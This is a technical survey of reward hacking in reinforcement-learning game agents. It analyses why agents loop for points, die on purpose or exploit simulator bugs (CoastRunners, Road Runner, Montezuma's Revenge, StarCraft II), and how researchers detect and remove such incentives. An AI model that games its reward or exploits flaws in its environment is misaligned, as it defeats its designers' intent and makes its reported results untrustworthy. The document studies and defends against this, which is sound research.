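A single prize of F points that takes T steps to reach is worth Fγᵀ.

In an invented racing game, an agent can earn 30 points every 60 steps by circling a few targets. Finishing the race takes 300 steps and ends the game, and the agent gets 1,000 points at the finish but none on the way. At four frames per step and 60 frames per second, one circuit of the targets takes 4 seconds and the race takes 20.

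| Discount factor γ | Value of looping | Value of finishing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 13 | 2 | Loop |
| 0.99 | 36 | 49 | Finish |
| 0.999 | 485 | 741 | Finish |
| 0.9999 | 4,985 | 970 | Loop |

At γ = 0.99, for example, γ⁶⁰ is about 0.547, so the loop is worth 30 × 0.547 / 0.453 ≈ 36. Discounting reduces the prize to about 4.9 percent of its undiscounted value, or 49.

A discount factor γ close to 1 gives rewards far in the future nearly their full weight. This raises the value of the loop more than that of the prize, because the prize can never be worth more than 1,000, while the value of the loop grows without limit as γ approaches 1. An endless loop will therefore beat any single prize if γ is high enough, however small the reward for each lap. In this game, the loop overtakes the prize at a γ of about 0.9994.

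The loop also wins when γ is below about 0.988, because the distant reward for finishing is then discounted too heavily to matter much. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a low discount factor can make the learned solution too myopic. Raising γ from 0.98 to 0.99 would stop the agent from circling, but raising it further to 0.9999 would bring the problem back.

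Circling for n laps and then finishing is never better than both circling forever and finishing immediately. Its value is a weighted average of the other two, (1 − γⁿᵏ) × loop + γⁿᵏ × finish, so it always lies between them.

The result changes if finishing leads to more points. If each race led straight to another one worth 1,000 points, racing would yield 3.3 points per step, compared with 0.5 for the loop. At γ = 0.9999, racing would be worth about 32,800. For a patient agent, value depends mostly on points per step, so an endless supply of new levels can be worth as much as an endless loop, or more.

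Hessel and colleagues tested discount factors in a tiny game that happens to contain a loop. The agent starts in the middle of a row of nine positions. Moving left loses 1 point, while moving right earns more the further right the agent is, up to nearly 2 points. Reaching the right-hand end earns another 9 points and ends the game. Just before that end, stepping left and then back right earns a net of at least a third of a point. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, repeating this forever is worth at least 16 points, while stepping to the end is worth about 11.

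Hessel and colleagues' agents did best with γ between 0.5 and 0.9 and worse on either side. The loop can't fully explain the drop at higher values, because agents already did poorly at 0.95, where finishing is still worth more than looping. Hessel and colleagues don't say whether any agent went back and forth. The formula identifies the better policy, but an agent may fail to learn it.

### What the episode cap changes

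Published scores are undiscounted, so the loop adds 30 points for every lap that fits under the episode cap.

With a cap of 300 steps, the agent has time for five laps, which earn 150 points, compared with 1,000 for finishing. The ALE's default cap of 108,000 frames is 27,000 steps, enough for 450 laps and 13,500 points. Looping passes 1,000 points on lap 34, a little over two minutes into the game.

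With a cap, the agent scores highest by circling until 300 steps remain and then finishing, which earns 14,350 points. To do that, it would have to know how much time is left, and an agent that sees only the last four screens usually can't tell.

In the invented game, an agent trained at γ = 0.99 would ideally finish the race and score 1,000. One trained at 0.9999 would circle until the cap and score 13,500, so it would rank far higher in a results table. Researchers who pick the discount factor with the best score would therefore pick the one that produces looping. Automatic tuning could have the same effect. Hessel and colleagues let agents adjust their own discount factor during training to raise the undiscounted return. In this game, that method would favour a move towards 0.9999 once the agent had found the loop.

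*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) recommends that papers state both the discount factor used in training and the one used for scoring, which is normally 1. With both discount factors and the cap, a reader can work out whether a suspected loop would have earned more than progress during training, in the published score, or in both.

### When the loop is only a local optimum

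The calculation so far assumes that the agent can race as well as it can circle. If it can, and circling still earns more than any other policy, the loop is a global optimum. An agent may also repeat an easy level because it is bad at the next one. That loop is a local optimum, since a much better player would earn more by moving on.

Training can keep the agent there. Suppose it spends a share p of its lives on the hard level and the rest replaying the easy one. It averages E points per life on the easy level and H on the hard level, so overall it averages:

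(1 − p)E + pH

While H is below E, any increase in p lowers this average, so training pushes p down. The agent could instead get better at the hard level, but each extra point of H adds only p points to the average. As p falls, improving H raises the average less, and the agent gets less practice at the hard level.

In the invented Road Runner example, E = 4,000 and H = 1,000. If every 100 lives spent on the hard level raise H by 10 points, the agent needs 30,000 lives there before moving on scores as many points as replaying. If it moves on half the time (p = 0.5), it needs 60,000 lives in total to get that practice. If training has already cut p to 0.01, it needs 3 million.

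Chrabaszcz and colleagues found that their evolution strategies stayed stuck in local optima for long periods. In the racing game Enduro, agents kept the car in the middle of the road and accelerated, bouncing back whenever they hit a rival. The researchers think such policies are hard to escape because they are easy to find and already score much better than random play.

Discounting can make an agent more likely to repeat a level when it has to lose a life to do so. The Road Runner agent that Saunders and colleagues trained had a discount factor of 0.99, so a point 500 steps away counted for less than 1 percent of an immediate one. The agent therefore gave almost no weight to the points a lost life might have brought near the end of the game. It mainly compared the points it could get in the next few seconds on Level 1 and on Level 2.

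Some agents have this incentive only because of a default setting. Castro notes that two common software libraries, Dopamine and Gymnasium, continue the episode after a lost life by default, while CleanRL and Stable Baselines3 end it. The same algorithm could therefore learn to die on purpose with one library and have no reason to with another.

The documented cases divide roughly as follows, judged by total reward without discounting:

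| Case | Type of optimum | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners | Global, if OpenAI's claim is right | The loop scored more than any normal race could |
| StarCraft II, shields | Probably global | Shields keep regenerating, and the agents can still win afterwards |
| Q*bert, blinking pyramid | Probably global | It paid nearly a million points before the cap |
| Montezuma's Revenge, treasure room | Unknown | It depends on how quickly the gems appear |
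| Kangaroo | Unknown | The best possible score from climbing is not known |
| Road Runner | Local | Level 2 pays more once the agent can play it |
| Q*bert, luring Coily | Local | Clearing one pyramid pays as much as seven lures |
| NetHack, camping | Local | Winning human games average 6.98 million points, against a median of 5,300 for the best contest entry |
| Alien | Local | A person scored at least 9,690, against averages below 6,000 for the agents |

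Dharna and colleagues instead sort cases by whether the fault lies in the reward or in a game that allows something its designers never intended. Their division is useful for deciding what to repair, but the one in the table is better for predicting what a stronger agent would do. Such an agent should eventually stop luring Coily, but it would have even less reason to leave the blinking pyramid because it would trigger the bug more reliably.

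### Reward clipping

All these comparisons use the game's own points, but many Atari agents train on rewards clipped to +1 and −1, as in the work of Mnih and colleagues. Clipping evens out differences in scale between games, whose highest possible returns range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023).

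Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) explain in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that clipping rewards makes an agent maximise how often it is rewarded instead of how much. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth up to 1,600 points, but after clipping it counts as 1. The researchers found that clipping sometimes led to qualitatively different behaviour.

If the 30 points for a lap in the invented racing game arrived all at once, a lap and the finish line would each count as 1. Looping would then be worth more than finishing at every discount factor, because the first lap's reward would arrive 240 steps sooner than the reward for finishing. At γ = 0.99, looping would be worth 1.2 and finishing 0.05, compared with 36 and 49 before.

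Clipping doesn't always favour loops. If the race gave its 1,000 points through 100 flags worth 10 each, spread evenly along the course, each flag would count as 1. Even if the loop's 30 points came from three separate targets, the discounted return at γ = 0.99 would be about 31 for racing and 4 for looping. After clipping, the better option depends on how many separate rewards each one offers and how soon they come.

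Clipping can also weaken the incentive to repeat a loop when its rewards are rare and large, such as the 1,000-point gems in Montezuma's Revenge. The Freiburg agents, which trained on unclipped rewards, went for valuable targets in both Alien and Space Invaders. In Space Invaders, the best agent hit the mother ship, which occasionally crosses the top of the screen, every time it appeared.

Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed rescaling the values the network learns to predict, which keeps the difference between large and small rewards. A later method instead compresses the agent's estimates of future return. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that this later method became the dominant way to train on unclipped Atari rewards and that Agent57 used it.

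Clipping is still in use, though. The agents in *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) trained on clipped rewards, but the paper reports their scores in ordinary game points. For results like these, a reader has to compare repetition with progress twice, first in clipped rewards to see what training encouraged, then in game points to see what the loop added to the score.

### Potential-based shaping

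Researchers can add a shaping reward without creating new loops if they give it the right form. A common mistake is to reward an agent for moving toward its goal without penalizing it for moving away. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm did this with a simulated bicycle, and their agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

Klassen (2016) works through a simplified version in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The agent loses 1 point for every move and gains 100 for reaching the goal. If it also gets a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, it gains 2 points overall for that move and still loses 1 for a move away. Each trip forward and back therefore earns 1 point, and without discounting or a time limit, enough trips will earn more than reaching the goal.

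The solution is to take the 3 points back when the bicycle moves away. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general version of this. The designer gives every state of the game a number Φ, called its potential, which might be higher closer to the goal. Each step then earns an extra reward of:

γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

Ng and colleagues proved that adding this reward does not change which policies are best, whatever potential the designer picks. They also proved that no other form of added reward can guarantee this without further assumptions about the game.

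The proof idea is easiest to see by adding up the extra reward over three steps, with each step discounted as usual:

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. In an endless game, the remaining γᵀΦ term shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. This leaves −Φ₀, which depends only on where the agent started. In a game that ends, the designer can get the same result by setting the potential of every final state to zero.

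A loop of k steps that returns to its starting state earns (γᵏ − 1)Φ₀. Without discounting, this is zero. With discounting, it can be slightly positive if the potential is negative, but repeating the loop forever multiplies this amount by 1 / (1 − γᵏ), so the total is −Φ₀, the same as for any other policy. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise says that steps in a loop can earn extra reward, but the agent can't gain overall by looping.

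The StarCraft II reward lacked this property because it rewarded damage to shields but subtracted nothing when they regenerated. The healing reward in Pokémon Red had the same flaw. If its designers had used the team's total health as the potential, each injury would have reduced the reward by about as much as the later healing increased it.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) tested both forms of reward on two small mazes, one with lava. Some agents received a bonus for each move that reduced their straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. Each trip back and forth between two squares took six actions, including turns, and earned up to 0.118. At γ = 0.99, repeating this forever is worth up to about 2, roughly as much as reaching the goal.

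None of the 20 agents with this bonus learned to reach the goal, and in tests they looped in almost every game. Agents given potential-based shaping with the same straight-line distances reached the goal in 97 percent of the final tests in one maze and 61 percent in the other. Agents without shaping reached it in 100 and 76 percent, so this shaping avoided the loop but did not help agents reach the goal more often.

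The theorem is about which policies are best and doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn one. In another version of the experiment, agents could see less of the maze and the potential was based on the shortest path. Three of the ten agents got stuck in loops and never learned the task. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected the small positive reward for each step, but when they changed the potential to make that reward negative, two of ten agents still failed. The researchers don't know the cause.

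Potential-based shaping can't correct a game score that already rewards looping more than finishing. In the invented racing game, giving the starting state a potential of −500 would add 500 to the value of every policy. At γ = 0.9999, looping would be worth 5,485 instead of 4,985, and finishing 1,470 instead of 970, so looping would still be ahead by 4,015. If looping really did earn more than finishing in CoastRunners, no choice of potential would have made finishing the best policy.

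Shaping might help with a local optimum, though only indirectly. Every policy gains the same amount, so replaying Level 1 of Road Runner would still earn more than playing Level 2 badly. But shaping can change what an agent tries early in training. Bahrpeyma explains that for simple agents that store a separate value for each action in each state, shaping has the same effect as using the potentials as initial estimates. A high potential for Level 2 could therefore lead such an agent to practise there before it had learned to prefer dying on Level 1.

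## Detecting repetition behind a high score

A calculation can show that an agent could score well by repeating a loop, but finding out whether a particular agent does so requires checking how it earned its points. The table lists six kinds of check, starting with those that take the least effort.

| Check | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch recorded games | An hour or so | Most obvious loops, including new ones | Loops that occur rarely or late in a game |
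| Log progress beside the score | A way to read the level, room or distance | Points that come without progress | Loops that also raise the progress measure |
| Look for patterns in the rewards | A list of every reward in game points | Loops that pay the same amounts in the same order | Loops with irregular pay |
| Vary the start | More test games | Play that depends on exact timing | Loops that work from anywhere |
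| Filter out a known exploit | A description of the exploit | That exploit | Every other exploit |
| Change the game and test again | Altered versions of the game | Reliance on whatever changed | Loops that the change leaves intact |

### Watching games and logging progress

Anyone can recognise a loop like the one in CoastRunners within a minute, but choosing which games to watch is harder. The Q*bert agent reached the blinking pyramid in only 8 of its 30 test games, so someone who watched three at random would have had a 38 percent chance of missing it. It makes sense to start with the highest-scoring games, then watch a few near the median to see whether the top scores are typical. The end of a long game matters more than the beginning, because an agent may play normally until it finds a loop.

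A progress measure tracks how far an agent has advanced, such as the number of levels cleared or rooms reached, separately from the score. If the score keeps rising while the progress measure stays flat, the agent may be repeating content.

Ecoffet and colleagues used the screen image to track the player's position, room and level in Montezuma's Revenge. One shade of red appears only in the player's figure, so their software could use it to find the player. A sudden jump from the right edge of the screen to the left meant the player had entered the next room, and leaving the treasure room meant a new level. They didn't read these values from the console's memory because the room number and the player's position change there at slightly different times.

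Dividing score by levels gives points per level, which would be much higher for an agent that stayed behind to farm points. The agents that Ecoffet and colleagues trained with knowledge of levels and rooms averaged 666,474 points and 49.7 levels, or about 13,400 points per level. The agents' longest game earned about 12,500 per level. The routes they learned from, which covered three levels, earned between 11,700 and 17,300 per level.

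The measure of progress has to suit the game. The boat in CoastRunners travelled a long way in its lagoon, so only distance along the course would have shown the problem. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) describes an agent in Bank Heist that kept collecting the same bonus, which reappeared whenever the agent changed level. A count of level changes would have risen along with the score, so a measure of how much of each level the agent completed would have been more useful.

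### Finding a loop in a log

In an invented log of two agents playing the same platform game, Agent A is still playing when the game reaches its 30-minute cap, while Agent B loses its last life after 12 minutes.

| Time | A: level | A: score | B: level | B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:00 | 1 | 1,900 | 1 | 1,700 |
| 2:00 | 2 | 4,100 | 2 | 3,900 |
| 3:00 | 2 | 5,600 | 2 | 5,800 |
| 4:00 | 3 | 8,200 | 3 | 8,000 |
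| 5:00 | 3 | 9,700 | 3 | 10,100 |
| 6:00 | 3 | 11,200 | 4 | 12,000 |
| 8:00 | 3 | 14,200 | 4 | 15,300 |
| 10:00 | 3 | 17,200 | 5 | 18,600 |
| 12:00 | 3 | 20,200 | 6 | 21,500 |
| 30:00 | 3 | 47,200 | – | 21,500 |

Agent A finishes with more than twice as many points, but it never leaves level 3. From 4:00 onwards it gains exactly 1,500 points a minute for 26 minutes, which is hard to explain except by repetition. A single such minute would be weak evidence, since the agent also gained 1,500 points between 2:00 and 3:00 and then moved on. The 26 minutes account for 39,000 of its 47,200 points, or 83 percent.

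The level might still be very long, with many similar items spread along it. The individual rewards help to rule this out. Between 5:00 and 6:00 they were:

- Agent A: 50, 50, 200, 50, 50, 200, 50, 50, 200, 50, 50, 200, 50, 50, 200
- Agent B: 100, 50, 300, 100, 400, 50, 500, 400

Agent A repeats a round of three rewards every 12 seconds. A program can find such patterns by comparing each reward with the one k places earlier, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. At k = 3, all of Agent A's comparisons match, but only two of Agent B's five do. Video of a single round would show whether the agent was collecting the same three items each time.

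This check needs the game's original point values. If the log contains clipped rewards, every gain is 1 and every sequence looks like a loop. Freeway would also trigger the check, since every successful crossing earns the same reward. The check could miss an agent that stays on the first level of NetHack killing monsters, because different monsters are worth different amounts.

### Varying the start

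Random waits before play, like those in the Freiburg experiment, mainly detect agents that have memorised a sequence of button presses. Ecoffet and colleagues tested each wait from 0 to 30 steps at least five times and also had the emulator repeat some actions at random.

Randomizing the game should break an exploit that needs exact timing, but it does little against a loop that works from anywhere. For example, some NetHack competition entries stayed in one place even though every game had a new dungeon.

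Starting the agent beyond the loop would be more informative. If Agent A started on level 4 and died immediately, it was probably repeating level 3 because it couldn't play the next one. If it played well, it either hadn't found the way out of level 3 or earned more by staying. This test requires an emulator that can restore a saved game state, which Go-Explore already relied on.

### Filters for known exploits

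Once researchers know about an exploit, they can write a rule that keeps it out of their results. They have written at least three such rules for Montezuma's Revenge.

To avoid training agents on routes that used the treasure-room bug, Ecoffet and colleagues discarded every route that ended on a lower level than the highest one the search had reached. A route that reached level two can't have used the bug on level one. It could have used the bug on level two, but this was unlikely because only one of the 100 searches got through that level.

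Mhammedi and Cohan applied their rule while testing trained agents. Their software discards a game after 30 consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points, the value of a gem. A game with 29 would pass, so the bug could still contribute up to 29,000 points, about 15 percent of their agents' average score. They don't report how many games the software discarded. If an agent used the bug in half its games and those were discarded, the average of the other half could look normal.

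Their rule for the middle-room bug uses images. Whenever the search earns points, it runs two tests:

1. It compares a patch of the screen, 20 by 20 pixels, with saved patches from the middle rooms of different levels. A close match means that the player is in that room.
2. It compares the last four frames in the area around the rope. A large change from one frame to the next suggests that the player has just jumped off.

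If both tests are positive, the search treats the jump as a death.

Somebody had to discover each exploit before anyone could write a rule for it. The 1,000-point rule would probably miss the middle-room loop, where the agent also earns points for picking up the key, and the image test would miss the treasure room. A log of level and score would flag both, because the agent stays on one level in each case. It might also flag an agent waiting for the key to return, but that agent would then finish the level, showing that the flag was a false alarm.

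### Time limits

The episode cap can determine whether a loop outscores progress, as in the invented racing game. In the log above, Agent A is far ahead under the half-hour cap, but a five-minute cap would put Agent B ahead by 10,100 points to 9,700.

Caps can also make different agents look alike. Toromanoff and colleagues note that three leading agents scored almost the same in Atlantis and Video Pinball because they all survived the full half hour. Mistakes about the cap can also make published scores unreliable. The same researchers consider an Atlantis score of 2,311,815 almost certainly wrong, since it seems impossible to earn that much in 30 minutes.

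The proposed SABER rules remove the cap on game length. A game continues until it is over or the agent has gone five minutes without a reward, with a practical limit of 100 hours. The five-minute rule is needed because some games freeze in the emulator. In BattleZone, more than 20 hours of random actions neither earned a point nor ended the game. The rule would also end a game of Tennis in which the agent never serves, but it gives the agent no incentive to serve.

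A rule that ends the game when an agent goes too long without a reward does not stop a loop that keeps producing rewards. Agent A never waits more than 12 seconds for a reward, so under this rule it could play for 100 hours and score about 9 million points without leaving level 3.

Toromanoff and colleagues found loops in their own agents. Besides Bank Heist, they name Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham, where agents settled early in training on a small, steady source of reward. They give no counts, but the last three were already among the eight games that Bellemare and colleagues listed in 2016 as having score exploits, which makes that list more credible.

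A very long game doesn't prove that an agent is looping. The best SABER agent was still scoring after 100 hours in Asteroids, Atlantis and Defender, and it may simply have been good at staying alive.

### Comparing scores with human records

Researchers often convert scores to a scale on which random play counts as 0 percent and a human reference score as 100 percent. Toromanoff and colleagues argue that the usual reference scores are those of beginners, and they use world records instead:

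percentage = 100 × (agent's score − random score) / (world record − random score)

The median world record comes to about 4,400 percent on the old scale. On the new scale, the paper's best agent had a median score of 3.1 percent and beat the world record in 4 of 58 games. It beat one record when play was capped at half an hour and none when play was capped at five minutes.

A suspicious score looks different depending on the reference used. The table applies both scales to two scores from earlier cases, DQN's average in Kangaroo and the Q*bert agent's approximate score when it found the blinking pyramid.

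| Score | Compared with the usual human reference | Compared with the world record |
|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo, 4,170 | 138% | 0.3% |
| Q*bert, 981,000 | about 7,400% | 41% |

Comparing an agent's score with the world record helps to expose loops that earn few points, but it can miss a loop that earns many. In Kangaroo, the comparison shows that a supposedly superhuman agent has barely started, while in Q*bert the agent's score still looks respectable. The records may also include points from repetition, since human players knew several of these tricks.

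### Games designed to mislead agents

*Deceptive Games* (Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) tested 36 programs on small games built so that an easy reward leads away from a better one. The programs came from a competition for playing unfamiliar video games, and each played every level ten times. Most of them planned by trying out moves in a simulation of the game and had not been trained to play, so the results may not carry over to trained agents.

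| Game | How it misleads | Successes in 360 games |
|---|---|---|
| Flower | A flower regrows after each picking and is worth more if left to grow | 133 |
| Butterflies | Catching every butterfly early wins, but gives up points from those still to hatch | 158 |
| SisterSaviour | Killing hostages pays more at once, but rescuing them lets the player defeat an enemy for a large reward | 14 |
| DeceptiZelda, first level | A safe exit is worth less than one beyond dangerous enemies | 4 |
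| WaferThinMints, no exit | The first nine pieces of food earn points and the tenth is fatal | 235 |
| WaferThinMints, with an exit | The same, but the player can win at any time by leaving | 48 |

Flower comes closest to the loops in older games. A program can keep picking the flower for a point or two, or wait and get up to 10 points each time. In 63 percent of games, programs failed to reach the 30 points that Anderson and colleagues required.

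However, success in these games depended mostly on score. In Butterflies, a program succeeded only if it delayed winning long enough to collect extra points. In WaferThinMints, adding an exit cut the number of successes by four-fifths, apparently because many programs took the immediate win. That might be good behaviour if the concern is agents that collect points instead of finishing, as in CoastRunners. These games can therefore reveal an agent that settles for a low-scoring loop, but an agent that puts points before finishing may do very well. Counting wins separately from points would make the games more useful for detecting repetition.

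### Testing agents on altered Atari games

Another approach is to train an agent on the ordinary game and then test it on a changed version that should be no harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) does this for 17 Atari games with about 30 changes. In one version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stays still after returning the ball. This should make the game easier, but an agent that has learned to rely on the paddle's position instead of the ball's can play worse.

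Every type of agent the researchers tested scored lower overall on the altered games. Agents that worked from a description of the objects on the screen had the smallest drop, about 20 percent. The researchers also recruited 128 people, who practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes before playing it and one altered version. These players generally maintained their scores on the altered version.

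If the monkeys and coconuts were removed from Kangaroo, an agent that had learned to climb to the joey should do at least as well as before, while one that had learned only to punch monkeys would lose its main source of points.

A lower score in the modified game doesn't by itself show that the agent was repeating anything, since some of the changes affected only colours or the positions of objects. The researcher would still need to log how high the kangaroo climbed in both the original and modified versions.

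*JAXtari* rewrites the games from scratch, which allows larger changes than earlier tools could make, such as moving Kangaroo's ladders. In tests on 15 games, agents trained on the normal versions mostly scored lower on altered ones. The agents also found the same shortcuts in Kangaroo and Bank Heist as agents trained in the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), so the rewritten games seem to preserve at least some of the original incentives.

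One could test for a loop directly by stopping items from reappearing and running the same trained agent again. If most of its points disappeared, they had probably come from collecting the same items repeatedly. This test would work less well in *JAXtari* for exploits based on bugs, because *JAXtari* aims to reproduce how the games play, not every detail of the original code. The treasure-room bug, for example, may not exist in its version of Montezuma's Revenge.

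## Removing the incentive to repeat, and what each remedy costs

Once researchers have confirmed a loop, they can change the reward, change the game so that the loop stops working, or have people demonstrate good play or judge the agent's play. Most published fixes stopped the loop that prompted them. Their drawbacks are less obvious, and few researchers have measured them.

### Changing the reward

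The most direct fix for a game like CoastRunners is to reward distance along the course instead of targets. The reward should count only distance beyond the furthest point the boat has reached, or take back points when the boat reverses, as potential-based shaping does. Otherwise the boat can earn points by going back and forth. In Kangaroo, Delfosse and colleagues' agents began completing levels once they were rewarded for progress toward the joey.

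Ecoffet and colleagues built a more elaborate version into the Go-Explore agents that return to earlier situations by playing. Each agent receives a stored route through Montezuma's Revenge as a list of places. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the next place on the list or any of the nine after it, and 3 for reaching the last. Standing still earns nothing, because the software merges consecutive entries for the same place. If the agent reaches a place that appears several times within those ten entries, its next target is the entry after the last appearance, so it can skip the detour. These agents averaged 97,728 points.

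This kind of reward requires defining a place, which here meant a combination of level, room, position and keys. The agents still received the game's own rewards, limited to between −2 and 2 per step, so in principle they could still have gained from the treasure room bug. A reward for progress removes the incentive to repeat only if it replaces the faulty score or outweighs the reward from the loop.

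Another option is to reward each item only once. In StarCraft II, for example, agents could earn reward only for damage that brings an enemy's combined hit points and shield points below their previous lowest total. For the invented enemy with 100 hit points and 50 shield points, removing the shield earns 50, removing it again after it recovers earns nothing, and killing the enemy earns the other 100, so the total is 150 however long the battle lasts.

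The drawback is that the reward now depends on the past. The same hit may be worth 50 or nothing, and an agent that sees only the last four screens can't tell which. Mhammedi and Cohan had a similar problem in Montezuma's Revenge, where a route can pass through one room several times. They gave their agents a fifth image, the screen at the moment of the last reward.

Giving each reward only once can also leave an agent with no reason to return to an area it should explore further. Ecoffet and colleagues call this detachment. An agent uses up the reward for unfamiliar places on the way to a promising area, goes elsewhere, and forgets the route. No reward is then left to lead it back. They argue that restoring the reward over time wouldn't help, because the same thing could happen again.

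A compromise is to reduce the reward each time, for instance to 1/√n of the first reward for the nth collection. A hundred collections then earn about 18.6 times the first reward instead of 100 times. But the total still grows without limit, so in a long enough game an agent can earn more by repeating than by finishing.

The easiest fix was probably the one in Pokémon Red, where Whidden only had to raise the threshold at which a screen counted as new. In the invented town with 1,600 different screens, a threshold that ignored the water and flowers would leave 100, and one that also ignored the two walking characters would leave one. However, a threshold that ignores a walking character may also ignore an item of the same size on the ground. Dharna and colleagues add that this fix was easy because the cause was so visible. They expect that in more complex problems it will be harder to identify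 which feature is attracting the agent.

### Changing the game

Patching a bug removes the opportunity to exploit it and does not change the reward. Depending on where the bug was, the patch may also make it a different game.

Ecoffet and colleagues found a flaw in how the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) reads the score in Montezuma's Revenge. The score rolls over when it passes a million, and the ALE treated the drop as a reward of −1 million. An agent that got that far would have had a strong reason to stop scoring just short of a million. After the researchers patched this, their best agents averaged 1.7 million points. The patch made the experiment more faithful to the game, since a human player loses nothing by passing a million.

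The blinking pyramid in Q*bert, by contrast, is part of the released game. Removing it would create a slightly different game, with no human records or earlier agents' scores to compare with. That matters little for training an agent to finish levels, but more for comparing learning methods.

Ending the training episode at the first death changes the agent's incentive without changing the game. In the invented Road Runner example, the agent scored 13,000 points by dying on purpose and 7,000 by moving on. If the episode ends at the first death, dying near the end of Level 1 earns 4,000 points and moving on earns 5,000, so the agent no longer gains by dying.

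Ecoffet and colleagues adopted this rule only to get around the ALE defect that affects agents on their last life, so training Go-Explore agents under it did not test whether it prevents score loops. They maintain that the rule didn't make the game easier.

An agent that trains this way never learns when losing a life is worthwhile, or how to continue afterward. The rule also doesn't prevent loops that involve no deaths.

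A narrower approach is to treat only the exploit as a failure, as Mhammedi and Cohan did with the middle-room jump in Montezuma's Revenge. They don't report a search without this rule, so it is unclear how much it helped.

They also used failure rules where they had no known bug to block. In three tasks with a simulated robot hand, the search earned a reward of 1 when the hand first touched a door handle, hammer or ball, and losing contact afterwards counted as a failure. This also prevents an obvious loop in which the hand touches the object, lets go and touches it again. But such a rule can exclude good solutions. In a different robot task, some of the successful routes Ecoffet and colleagues found involved throwing an object onto a shelf, which a rule against losing contact would have rejected.

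### When one repair uncovers another exploit

Training favours the policy that receives the most reward among those it can find. If researchers block that policy, the next best may be the behaviour they wanted or another exploit.

StarCraft II seems to be an example. Dharna and colleagues write that after the team patched the shield exploit, the agents "managed to break the simulator itself" by leaving the area where they controlled their units, so the built-in AI fought for them. The team noticed this only when they looked at what the agents were doing.

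The order of events is uncertain, though. Jakob Foerster, who described this exploit, places it in the first experiments without a shaping reward, but the shield exploit depended on one, so the two may have come from separate lines of work.

The team fixed the problem by stopping the built-in AI from intervening at the boundary. They could have penalised the agents for leaving instead, but the penalty would have had to outweigh whatever the agents gained. The Seaquest agents that never surfaced for oxygen show what can happen when a penalty is too small. Changing what happens at the boundary avoids having to choose the size of a penalty, but it requires access to the code that connects the agents to the game.

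The sequence is clearer in another experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, in which two teams of agents learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. At first the world had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and kept running away with it, using it to block the seekers' view. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it. The agents then developed the kinds of strategies the researchers had hoped for, such as blocking doorways with boxes. Later, the agents exploited faults in the simulated physics. The seekers learned to ride on top of boxes, and the hiders learned to push ramps out through the outer wall.

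These agents weren't repeating content for points, but the same could happen after someone fixes a loop. Patching a loop therefore also means retraining the agent and watching what it does.

### Learning from human play

Human players usually try to finish a race or clear a level, so recordings of their games could show an agent what the score leaves out. Hester and colleagues introduced deep Q-learning from demonstrations, which adds such recordings to an improved version of DQN.

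The network first trains on the recordings alone, for 750,000 updates. It learns the value of each action from the rewards in the recordings, as in ordinary DQN, but it also incurs a penalty unless it clearly prefers the action the person took:

penalty = max over all actions a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, human's action)

Here Q(s, a) is the network's estimate of the value of action a in situation s. The margin m(a) is 0 for the human's action and 0.8 for every other action. Suppose the human moved right, and the network values moving right at 5.0 and jumping at 4.5. The largest term in the brackets is 4.5 + 0.8 = 5.3, so the penalty is 5.3 − 5.0 = 0.3. Training then raises the value of moving right or lowers that of jumping until moving right is at least 0.8 higher.

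The agent then starts to play and learns from both the recordings and its own games. It never discards the recordings, but the penalty applies only to them. In its own games, the agent still learns from the score, so it can still earn points from any loop that earned them before.

Road Runner had the smallest set of recordings of the 42 games tested, and the person recorded never scored more than 20,200. The agent trained with recordings stayed ahead of the one trained without them for the first 36 million steps. After that the two were about level, and both ended above 50,000. The recordings helped the agent learn faster but had no clear effect on its final score, as one would expect if the most rewarding strategy had stayed the same.

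A lower score might have been the better outcome here, since anyone who wants an agent that plays through the levels would prefer one that scores 20,000 by doing so to one that scores 50,000 by replaying Level 1. But the agent that only imitated the person isn't a convincing example, because it was probably just playing badly. Its average was close to the person's worst game, and imitation did worse than the person in all 42 games. Choosing between these agents would require knowing which levels they reached, but Hester and colleagues report only scores.

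Recordings made a much larger difference in Montezuma's Revenge, where the average rose from 0.1 to 4,638, because the agent without them hardly ever found a reward. In Kangaroo, the person scored up to 36,300, presumably by completing levels, yet the agent averaged 14,682 with recordings and 13,567 without them. Showing an agent a higher-scoring strategy evidently doesn't guarantee that it will adopt it.

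The way these agents counted rewards may also have encouraged repetition. Hester and colleagues used the natural logarithm of one plus the points instead of clipping rewards. A 1,000-point bonus then counts as 6.9 and a 100-point item as 4.6, so ten of those items count almost seven times as much as the bonus, although both give 1,000 points.

*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up, used the original rewards and compressed the network's value estimates instead. It applied the imitation penalty only to the expert player's best playthrough. It also raised the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999, so a reward 500 steps away keeps 61 percent of its value instead of less than 1 percent. The agent was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to complete the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, and it outscored the expert in 34 of 42 games.

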